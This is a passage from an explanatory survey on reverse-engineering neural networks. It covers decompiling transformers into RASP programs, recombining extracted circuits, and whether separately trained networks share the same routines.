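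The language model gives this assumption some support. Switching off 98 per cent of its working subcomponents raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.94, which should not have been possible if every token needed all of the model's machinery. But the remaining error could hide computation that doesn't divide so neatly. The method fails where the assumption fails, because it has no basis for separating two mechanisms that are always in use. This is why the 50 subcomponents of the output matrix in the toy network with 100 functions point in more or less arbitrary directions.

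The computation required is a more practical obstacle. The predictor of causal importance is itself a transformer and has about 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it analyses. Decomposing the model took about a quarter as many tokens as training it, but each step also required several extra passes for the adversary. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is still small, is over 100 times larger than the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

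The researchers also admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand of a split. The choice matters because a stricter standard would make more subcomponents count as important. With superposition, every idle mechanism adds a little noise, which normally cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could remove all the mechanisms whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, changing the output of even a good decomposition. When they evaluate a split, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so it is more likely to exploit systematic faults than chance patterns in the noise.

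They also lack a principled measure of simplicity. A rank-one matrix that is rarely used can still have more than one function. One of the subcomponents that carry "female" in the princess example also responds to scientific text, so it has the same naming problem as the successor head.

The diagrams of the princess and bracket circuits show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular input, but not the rule by which it did so. So computing an output still requires running the original model.

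## Can software recover a readable program from a trained network?

A program would supply the missing rule, so a person could use it to work out the network's answer by hand, without running the network. Researchers need a language that can express what a transformer does before they can build a decompiler for transformers.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small language for this, called RASP. Each RASP variable holds one value per token position. Elementwise operations change each position's value separately, as an MLP block does. A "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values found there, so the two together behave like an attention head. This program reverses a text:

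```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The positions (indices) in "hey" are 0, 1 and 2, so length − indices − 1 gives 2, 1 and 0. The first line therefore makes position 0 read from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0. The second line copies the letters from those positions, which gives "yeh".

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer can't repeat its layers at will, but it does have functions. Weiss and colleagues' program for checking two kinds of bracket defines a function called pair_balance once, then calls it for round brackets and again for curly ones. A reverse engineer would like to recover this kind of routine from the weights.

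### Tracr and attempts to reverse it

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first traces the program into a graph with one node for each operation. If the source calls a function twice, the graph contains two groups of nodes with no boundary around either, much as when a conventional compiler inlines a function. Tracr then works out which values each variable can take and translates each node separately, using a library of hand-built blocks. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, and a select–aggregate pair becomes an attention head. After assigning the blocks to layers, Tracr reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weights.

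One of their examples computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Twelve of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. Developers of an interpretability tool can find errors in the tool's description of this network by checking the source code.

Baker (2023, master's thesis), Langosco and colleagues (2024), and Thurnherr and Riesen (*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, 2024) all tried to recover the RASP program from the compiled weights. Training examples are easy to produce because, as *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* points out, compiling a random program is much easier than describing an existing network. FUNCRE's developers got their labels in a similar way.

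A decompiler that works on Tracr's networks could easily fail on trained ones. Tracr builds every network from the same set of hand-built blocks and keeps variables separate, so there is no superposition. It also leaves out layer normalisation, a step in ordinary transformers that rescales the residual stream before each block reads from it.

Lindner and colleagues found that even limited training can change how a compiled network represents information. They compressed a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream by training a single matrix, freezing all the other weights and penalising changes to each layer's output. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store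 the position as a quantity along one dimension. Ordinary training has none of these restrictions, so a trained network could differ from a compiled one far more. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a tool.

### Translating a trained network exactly

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start with networks trained in the ordinary way. They translate a whole network into an equivalent program, then shrink the program until a person can read it. D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, has weighted averages like those of real attention heads, and its operations can contain any matrix the network has learned.

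A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1. If t is the token variable and p the position variable, the residual stream starts as Et + Pp, where E and P are learned matrices. An attention head in the first layer scores how well position i's query matches position j's key:

score = (Et_i + Pp_i)ᵀ QᵀK (Et_j + Pp_j)

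Multiplying this out gives four terms, one for each pairing of token and position. The token–token term is t_iᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)t_j. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a single entry gives the amount this term adds to the attention from one token to another, such as from "b" to "o". Each term becomes one select line in the program.

Rotating the residual stream changes E, Q and K, which rules out a direct match on stored weights, but the changes cancel in the product EᵀQᵀKE. Two networks that differ only by a rotation therefore have the same product matrix, and software can compare it with a stored pattern.

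Layer normalisation gets in the way, because it divides by the standard deviation of the residual stream, which varies with the input. The translation is exact only if a constant can replace that division:

(x − x̄)γ / √(σ² + ε) + β → (x − x̄)γ′ + β

Huang and colleagues train the constants and check whether the network still behaves the same, as it should under what they call the linear layer norm assumption. Only some networks satisfy this assumption closely.

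The exact program is usually far too long to read. Each head makes a new variable from every existing one, and splitting the MLP block into one operation per variable then doubles the total. With four heads, the first layer turns two variables into 10 and then 20, and each further layer multiplies the number by ten. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network with four heads translates into 56 lines. A four-layer network with four heads per layer translates into 16,201,616 lines, including 16 million select lines in the last layer.

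### Pruning the program to three lines

Software then prunes the program by learning which parts it can replace with constants, much as it learns a weight mask. It first prunes connections between whole components, then splits what remains into separate paths, and finally prunes individual pairings of queries and keys, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the pruned program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy reaches 90 per cent, and choose the shortest program that meets this threshold.

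They trained both of the networks above to name the most frequent letter in a string. Both translations shrink to equivalent programs of three lines, which look like this in simplified notation:

```
a1 = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
scores = project(a1, each letter to itself)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the string "obro", with a marker before and after it, the first line averages six token vectors, so the entry for "o" is 2/6 and the entries for "b", "r" and the two markers are 1/6 each. The second line leaves out the markers and uses the other entries as scores, so "o" scores highest. The third line only turns the scores into probabilities. On random strings of up to 150 tokens, the two programs agreed with their networks at least 99 per cent of the time.

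### A library of primitives

The last step replaces the matrices and MLP operations that remain after pruning with simple named operations, called "primitives", from a library. Different attention primitives attend to the same token as the current one, the previous position, every third position, a particular marker, or everything equally. Primitives for MLP blocks include doing nothing and keeping only the largest number in a list.

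This is close to signature matching, but FLIRT compares stored bytes, whereas this software puts library entries into the network and checks whether the predictions still agree. For attention and output matrices, it tries the entries in a fixed order and accepts the first that keeps match accuracy above 95 per cent of its previous value. An entry can look quite different from the learned matrix it replaces, as long as the differences don't affect the predictions.

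In the published programs, the library replaced only 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of output projections and 19 per cent of MLP operations. For the rest, the software simplifies the matrix or displays sample inputs and outputs, and a person has to work out what the operation does. Like FLIRT, the software can name only what is already in its library, which Huang and colleagues wrote by hand. They included some entries that suit their own test tasks, such as one that compares the numbers of 0s and 1s.

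### What the programs look like

One network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Its program is below, without the special rules for markers. Each select line matches q, a value from the current position, against k, a value from each of the other positions.

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k == q)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
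prediction = softmax(project(a2))
```

The first two lines record the previous token at every position. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has copied 14 and 23, so the current token is 23. The third line looks for a position whose previous token was 23 and finds the 6, which the fourth line fetches as the next output. These lines describe an induction head and the earlier head that feeds it. Every operation matched a library entry, so the software produced the program without human help. But the library contains only the separate steps, so a person still had to recognise the whole as an induction head.

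The program is also more general than a typical circuit. The number to copy could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit would need a connection to every position and would work for only one list length. The program handles every position and list length with a single select line that takes the current token as its argument.

The same library entries appear in programs for other tasks. "The previous position" is also in two programs for copying lists in which numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbours can't. "The same token" is in one of those two programs, in a program for counting upwards, and in one for copying a list backwards. This is evidence that separately trained networks use some of the same operations, although these are so basic that they are more like single instructions than library functions.

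The sorting program is less like something a programmer would write. The RASP program that Lindner and colleagues compiled counts, for each number, how many others in the list are smaller, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The trained network outputs the sorted list one number at a time. At each step it attends most to numbers slightly larger than the last one, then keeps the strongest candidate. The two differ partly because the RASP program has to output the whole list at once. None of the learned operations matched the library, but a person can still read them from the matrices.

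Another network learned a language in which "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and brackets can be up to four deep. It attends equally to every symbol so far, including a marker at the start, which gives it each symbol's share of the input rather than its count. It can avoid the errors that OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit makes on long lists by comparing the other shares with the marker's, because the marker appears exactly once. The program allows another "a" if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the marker's share. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The difference between "a" and "b" is 1/4, which is less than 4/4, so another bracket can open.

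### Which networks can be decompiled

Earlier theoretical work suggested that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues therefore trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and 17 formal languages, where the network must predict which symbols may come next.

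| Type of task | Handled longer inputs: decompiled | Handled longer inputs: not decompiled | Failed on longer inputs: decompiled | Failed on longer inputs: not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal language | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, judging whether the number of 1s is even, and copying strings with many repeated symbols.

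These results are impressive for ordinary trained networks, but the figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. For each task, the researchers tried 108 combinations of settings and kept the network that did best on long inputs. Three of the nine formal-language programs contain no attention, and one of those, for strings made up only of 1s, always makes the same prediction. Two of the 22 published programs scored below the 90 per cent threshold, at 80 and 86 per cent, once library entries had replaced the learned operations, though both tasks have another program that stayed above it.

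Huang and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. In the table, a network counts as handling long inputs if it was more than 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. The last two columns show how many different circuits remained after pruning and how many different programs resulted.

| Task | Handled long inputs | Decompiled | Circuits | Programs |
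|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit, three strings interleaved | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Count upwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Over all the tasks, 56 of the 80 networks handled long inputs and 56 could be decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other. So the link between the two abilities is strong but less exact than the first set of results suggests.

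The row for the most frequent letter is encouraging for anyone looking for routines, because seven different circuits turned out to be the same program. A search that compared circuits would have missed this, since the circuits differ in which head or layer performs each step, and a program doesn't record that.

Other tasks have more than one solution, and a single network can switch between them during training. After 3,300 training steps, one network that copied lists without repeated pairs matched the last two tokens separately and added the results. By the end of training, its accuracy had hardly changed, but its MLP block now combined three tokens into one representation before matching them.

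### What a failed decompilation means

When the method fails on networks that can't handle long inputs, Huang and colleagues don't consider the method at fault, because they think such networks probably rely on shortcuts that have no short program. They found some evidence for this when they removed the method's most restrictive assumption by restoring the original layer normalisation. Most of the networks that had failed still couldn't be pruned to a small circuit.

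The researchers also took six networks that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest ones, and had the software try to match them only on the short inputs. It could then decompile three of them, so the obstacle for those three was presumably their erratic behaviour on long inputs. It could not decompile the other three even on inputs where they gave the right answers, so they may solve the task in a way that is hard to write as a program.

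This explanation could excuse any failure. A better test is the five formal languages where decompilation failed even though the network handled long inputs, because shortcuts are a less likely explanation there. In all five, decompilation failed because a constant couldn't replace the division in layer normalisation. Theory predicts that a closely related dialect of RASP can't express one of these languages, so that failure is unsurprising. But another is the bracket language with a maximum depth of three, which does have a short program. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing "four times" to "three times" in the depth-four program would give a correct program for depth three. Either the network does something else, or the method failed to recover the program it uses.

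A successful decompilation shows that the program is enough to reproduce most of the network's behaviour, but the network may contain other mechanisms that do the same job, as the double-addition networks seemed to. Match accuracy is also measured on random inputs, and nobody has tested these programs against the kind of adversary that Bushnaq and colleagues used on their subcomponents.

### Language models

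In slides about the work, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably can't be turned into a short RASP program, because a faithful program would have to cover the grammar, facts about the world and huge number of other things in the model's training data. When Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, they also didn't expect anyone to write a strong language model in it. Huang and colleagues think that language models may still contain short subprograms for particular tasks, and that induction heads are the best reason to think so. They leave the search for such subprograms to future work.

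The method would need major changes before it could work on a model like GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. By the researchers' formula, the exact translation would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing them all out, but the matrices would still be a problem. The test tasks used at most about 150 different tokens, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257, so a single token–token matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries. Most recent language models also encode positions differently. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle, since Huang and colleagues cite other researchers who fine-tuned language models to work without it, with little loss of performance.

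Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* proposes TLang, a language that is closer to real models. Its variables are features, which can overlap as they do in superposition, and its operations are single attention heads and MLP neurons. It also supports rotary position embeddings, the method modern language models use to encode positions. Rousell wrote programs for induction and indirect-object identification by hand and compiled them into weights. A decompiler could use TLang as its output format, but TLang does not yet recover programs from trained weights.

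Rousell also gives a reason to expect that even induction, the best-known subprogram, will be messy. When other researchers tested the usual two-step description of it, the description explained only 35 per cent of the improvement from the induction heads. To explain more, they had to let the first head look back over three tokens instead of one, and add two more heads. A decompiler that returned the two-step program for such a model would leave out most of what the heads contribute.

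For some purposes, people may not need a program for the whole model. Programmers fix faults in web browsers without proving that the browser will never crash. They find the routine responsible, change it, and check that the code that depends on it still works. Similarly, someone repairing a language model would find the mechanism behind one fault, describe how it behaves on a limited set of inputs, and show that the repair has no side effects on those inputs. This requires much less coverage than full decompilation but much more reliability. A program that agrees with the model on 90 per cent of random inputs would not be good enough, because the fault could easily be in the other 10 per cent.

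## Do extracted parts still work when they are removed and recombined?

Any C program can call strcpy, including programs that strcpy's author never saw. The program only has to put two addresses where the calling convention requires them. If a neural network contains comparable routines, researchers should be able to take one out, connect it to something else, and find that it still performs the same function.

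Recombining extracted parts is a stricter test than checking whether two circuits overlap. Two circuits can overlap just because both include general components that every task uses. A recombined part has to work with parts it was never connected to during training, and it will probably fail if it depends on something the researchers didn't extract.

Networks also have no written interfaces. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary software, where interfaces and behavioural contracts let a programmer reason about one component at a time. In a network, a part's inputs have to arrive in the directions its weights read, and its output has to use directions that the next part reads. An extracted part also depends on the values that researchers substitute for everything they removed. Programs have no equivalent of this dependence,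 and it causes problems as soon as researchers try to join two circuits.

### Ten ways to edit a string

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to make ten kinds of edit. Four of them join two strings or delete one of two. The other six change a single string:

| Edit | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
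| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The input names the edit, and the model gets these six right at least 94 per cent of the time.

To find the circuit for an edit, the researchers learn a mask over the frozen model's activations, much like a weight mask. Each activation z becomes mz + (1 − m)z̄, where m is its learned mask value and z̄ is its average over examples of that edit. By the end of training, m is effectively 1 for activations in the circuit and 0 for the rest. As a check, the researchers compiled four of the edits into transformers with Tracr, and the method found exactly the right neurons.

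They then ran each circuit on the other edits. Overlap between circuits was a poor guide to how well they performed. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift share 36 to 42 per cent of their combined activations, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for most pairs, yet they did worse on other edits than the remaining circuits did.

The circuits for echo, repeat and swap can also copy, but the copy circuit can't echo, repeat or swap. One would expect this if all three contained a copying routine plus something extra, and the copy circuit, the smallest of the ten, does lie largely inside the others. At the positions where swapping and copying give different outputs, the copy circuit's cross-task faithfulness on swap is 0.01, where 1 would mean that its outputs matched the full model's. Its overall score on swap is 0.64 because most of a swapped string is the same as a copied one.

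Mondorf and colleagues also joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that either circuit keeps. The table gives the accuracy of some of these unions, and of the circuits that form them, on various edits.

| Circuits joined (A + B) | Edit tested | A alone | B alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat + reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap + repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
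| Swap + reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Repeat + reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap + reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |
| Reverse + echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |
| Swap + repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The losses seriously weaken the comparison with library code, since a library function doesn't normally stop working because a program loads another one. Joining the swap circuit to the repeat circuit keeps every activation of the repeat circuit, but the combined circuit can no longer repeat anything. Part of the cause may be the substituted values. The union takes these averages from examples of the first circuit's edit, so A + B can behave differently from B + A.

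The gains are harder to interpret because the full model can already echo, and a larger set of activations restores more of the full model. The repeat and reverse circuits may therefore contain most of the echo circuit between them. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would be a useful comparison. The union also isn't what a programmer means by combining functions, because both circuits run on the same input and neither receives the other's result. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the first one's activations towards those the model uses for another edit.

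### Thirty-nine circuits for speech sounds

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined far more circuits. They extracted the circuits from HuBERT, a speech model, with one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether a recorded syllable contains its sound.

Plain unions worked badly here too, and the researchers identified two reasons. One is that some circuits keep 2 to 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the denser circuit dominates the union. They corrected for this by multiplying each circuit's mask by t/d, where d is its density in a given matrix and t is the geometric mean of all the circuits' densities there. If two circuits have densities of 2 and 18 per cent, t is 6 per cent, so the correction triples the sparse circuit's mask and cuts the dense one's to a third.

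The other reason is interference, where a weight that one circuit needs disrupts another. The algorithm therefore works on one matrix at a time, and lets circuits share a merged mask for that matrix only if each circuit's F-score stays within 0.02 of its original value. It merges circuits in pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on. If a later merge fails, the circuits keep any sharing that passed earlier.

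To transcribe a syllable, the system uses a separate circuit to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged circuits then identify the two sounds, and a fixed template puts them in order. The system was right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent when the circuits were not merged.

So dozens of circuits can coexist in one model if software tests every merge. But the result is weaker evidence that HuBERT contains reusable routines. At least some circuits share 99.5 per cent of the matrices, and all of them share 30.3 per cent, but only because the algorithm merged their masks. The ability to transcribe syllables comes from the template, which the researchers supplied, and not from merging, since the separate circuits do it slightly better. Each module passes on only the name of a sound, so the vowel and consonant circuits never have to use each other's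 activations.

### Image classifiers with one module per class

Software engineers have tried to make trained classifiers easier to maintain by cutting them into modules. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, made one module for each class in an image classifier, so that a developer could replace a faulty module without retraining the whole model. To make the module for cats, for example, they run training images of cats through the network and remove the neurons that none of those images activate. They also use a limited number of images from other classes, because a module built only from cats could not distinguish cats from anything else. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extended the idea to recurrent networks.

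Splitting a classifier this way lowered accuracy by an average of 1.77 per cent. New classifiers built from modules of the same dataset did 2.5 per cent better than the comparison models, but mixing modules from different datasets lowered accuracy by 7.63 per cent. Pan and Rajan point out that modules from different datasets were never trained to distinguish each other's classes. A module that can tell cats from the other animals in its own dataset might well respond to a leopard from another. Its score is reliable only among the classes it was trained with, which severely limits reuse.

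These modules are also unlike library routines, since each one runs from the pixels to an answer. The early layers of an image classifier detect edges and textures that many classes need, so they are the best candidates for shared code. This method instead copies them into every module.

### A test near the decision boundary

Lee and colleagues think that accuracy is too lenient a test of whether a network has been split properly, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree on difficult cases. They concentrate on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer. Their definition of "decompositionality" has three conditions, which they set as follows in their experiments:

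- The reassembled model disagrees with the original on at most 10 per cent of the inputs nearest the boundary. These are the 20 per cent with the smallest gap between the top two scores.
- No two components have more than half of their combined units in common.
- Every component is at least 30 per cent smaller than the original model.

The researchers make one component per class by learning a mask over the frozen network. Some training inputs lie almost exactly on the boundary between two answers. The researchers create these by altering an input until the model's answer changes, then repeatedly halving the distance between two versions that get different answers. The reassembled model chooses the class whose component scores highest.

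| Text classifier and method | Disagreement near boundary | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small, 14 topics (DBPedia), learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-Small, 4 topics (AG News), learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| BERT-Small, 14 topics, ordinary pruning (Wanda) | 1.0% | 0.99 | No |

The last row shows why the definition needs a limit on overlap. Ordinary pruning preserved the model's answers almost perfectly by keeping nearly the same subnetwork for every class. Two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed in every configuration because the reassembled models disagreed too often with the originals whenever their components were distinct.

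Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed and vision models can't. The evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak, because decomposition succeeded on only one of two text tasks, both with the same small model. The failure on the other task, AG News, suggests that the task matters as well as the architecture.

Even the successful case includes components too inaccurate to be worth reusing. The worst one differed from the original model on 51 per cent of inputs near its own boundary, and the reassembled classifier passed because other components compensated. The definition requires only that the components work together in their original arrangement. It also penalises shared units, so a network could fail because all its classes used one common routine.

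### Creating boundaries during training

If trained networks don't split cleanly into modules, developers could train networks that do. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) adds terms to the training loss for cohesion within modules and coupling between them. But Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, found that combining modules made with this method reduced accuracy by over 40 per cent without further training.

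Ngo and colleagues' method, MODA, acts directly on each layer's activations during training. It encourages images of the same class to activate the same neurons and images of different classes to activate different ones, and it penalises total activation. The resulting modules can be as small as 2.1 per cent of the original model without a loss of accuracy. When the researchers replaced a weak model's module for one class with one from a stronger model, accuracy rose by an average of 12 per cent on that class and 3.5 per cent on the others. This is good evidence that training can make parts replaceable, but they had to decide in advance that each class would be a module.

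OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers don't require that decision. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training goes on. Each neuron ends up with few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one job over many neurons. As a result, the circuits for their test tasks were only about a sixteenth of the usual size.

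In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need far more compute than ordinary ones, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to be as efficient.

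They also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. A "bridge" before each attention and MLP block translates between the two models' activations. During training, some runs start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and the sparse model learns to keep the final output close to the ordinary model's. A bridge is in effect an interface, but researchers have to train new bridges for each pair of models.

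Gao and colleagues then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They also edited a channel so that a line with "return True" looked more like one with "while True", which would end in a colon. This made the ordinary model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was smaller. They call these results preliminary. The results cover two hand-picked channels and one four-layer ordinary model.

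### An adder connected to a multiplier

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested recombination more directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained a small feedforward network to take two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, keeping the last seven binary digits of each answer. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed many of them towards zero.

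They then set each of the 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured how much each answer changed. For each operation, they kept the quarter of the weights in each matrix with the largest effect, leaving out any whose effect was negligible, and called the result a functional token. Without the penalty, a token contained about a quarter of the network and performed its operation imperfectly. With a strong penalty, few weights had any effect, and the smallest token for a(a + b) contained about 1 per cent of the weights. Tokens did better on their own operations than on the others. Most of this specialisation was in the last hidden layer, while the first layer remained largely shared.

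The researchers next computed a(a + b) without its own token, by connecting the other tokens in two ways. Suppose a is 3 and b is 5. One route uses the addition token to get 8, then the multiplication token to multiply 8 by 3 and get 24. The other uses the squaring and multiplication tokens to get 9 and 15, then adds them. Neither route involved retraining. With the stronger penalties, both did at least as well on average as the original network did on a(a + b).

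This is the closest any of these experiments comes to calling one routine on another's output, but the task made it much easier than it would be inside a language model. Each token is a masked copy of the whole network that takes and returns ordinary binary numbers. The researchers round one token's output to zeros and ones and feed it into the next, as one command-line program can pass text to another. The format comes from the training data, so they don't need to translate an internal representation. That translation step may be what prevented the double-addition networks from sharing one adder.

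The rewiring also worked without the sparsity penalty, although the parts were larger. In principle, someone could connect two full copies of the network this way, since it already outputs a + b and ab separately. So the rewiring shows that the tokens compute their functions well enough to be useful elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that sparsity is necessary or that the functions were separate inside the network.

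The standard of comparison was fairly low, too. Shi and colleagues count accuracy digit by digit, so guesses would often be right. The worst of the original networks got 78 per cent of the digits of a(a + b) right. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven digits right only about 18 per cent of the time. The rewired versions also pass the numbers through twice as many layers, which could help with a two-step calculation. And the researchers chose the tokens using the same examples they tested them on.

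### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Training a network to be sparse shows that a network can do a task with small, fairly separate parts. An ordinary network isn't trained to be sparse, so it could do the same task with parts that are harder to separate. The best direct comparison is *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters.

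A language model wrote each rule, and the researchers tested it by removing the weight everywhere the rule did not apply. A good rule had to preserve at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect in this test, and at most 25 per cent could remain when the weight was kept only where the rule did not apply. They repeated this on ten sets of new text. They compared a sparse and an ordinary transformer with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse one, 9.6 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. The figures were 15 per cent for OpenAI's sparse model and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model.

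Methods that read individual weights or trace short circuits are therefore likely to do much worse on ordinary models. Ordinary models may still have routines, because a routine can be spread over many weights that mean little by themselves. Some of the algorithms may be the same even if the connections that implement them differ. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and ordinary transformers learn the same basic circuit patterns, in which case researchers could study a sparse model to learn what to look for in an ordinary one. So far they have little evidence for this beyond the bridge experiments and some similarities in behaviour, such as both kinds of model doing badly at predicting largely the same tokens.

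## Do different networks, or different analyses of one network, yield the same routines?

A catalogue of neural routines, like a file of FLIRT signatures, would be worth building only if separately trained networks contained the same routines. Two analysts studying the same network would also have to produce the same entries, which is far from guaranteed.

### What "the same" could mean

Two networks could share a behaviour, an algorithm, a set of features, or the location where they do a job, and they can share any one of these without the others. The networks that learned to name the most frequent letter, for example, used the same program but implemented it with seven different circuits.

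An exact location is the least useful of the four. As Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out, the number of an attention head within its layer is arbitrary. If heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 keep track of noun phrases, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do so after retraining from a different random start. He proposes five other ways in which circuits in two models could correspond:

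| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | change behaviour in the same way when removed |
| Developmental | appear at similar points in training |
| Positional | lie at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a share of the whole |
| Relational | have similar internal structure and similar links to other parts |
| Configurational | have similar positions in the space of possible weights |

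Trott considers the functional axis the most important. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, since they appear in many models, at roughly similar points in training and at roughly similar depths, and always depend on an earlier head. Trott knows of no work on whether their weights correspond across models.

He also tracked previous-token heads, which he calls "1-back" heads, during training. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in models of the same size. The timing was also similar across sizes, though larger models developed the heads earlier and faster, and their best heads were more specialised.

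This is encouraging for a catalogue of routines, but 1-back heads are about as simple as a routine can be, and all of these models belong to one family. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they do with the information.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can compare algorithms more closely in small networks. Many have used modular addition, which wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so that 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that networks could use for it. Both place the numbers around a circle. On a clock, the hours are 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

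The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The numbers 5 and 8 also sum to 1. Their midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees, and doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer has two opposite slices of the pizza.

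This method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer c show the same weakness:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which falls to zero as a and b approach opposite positions.

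The real networks added modulo 59 and used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. A pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. A clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

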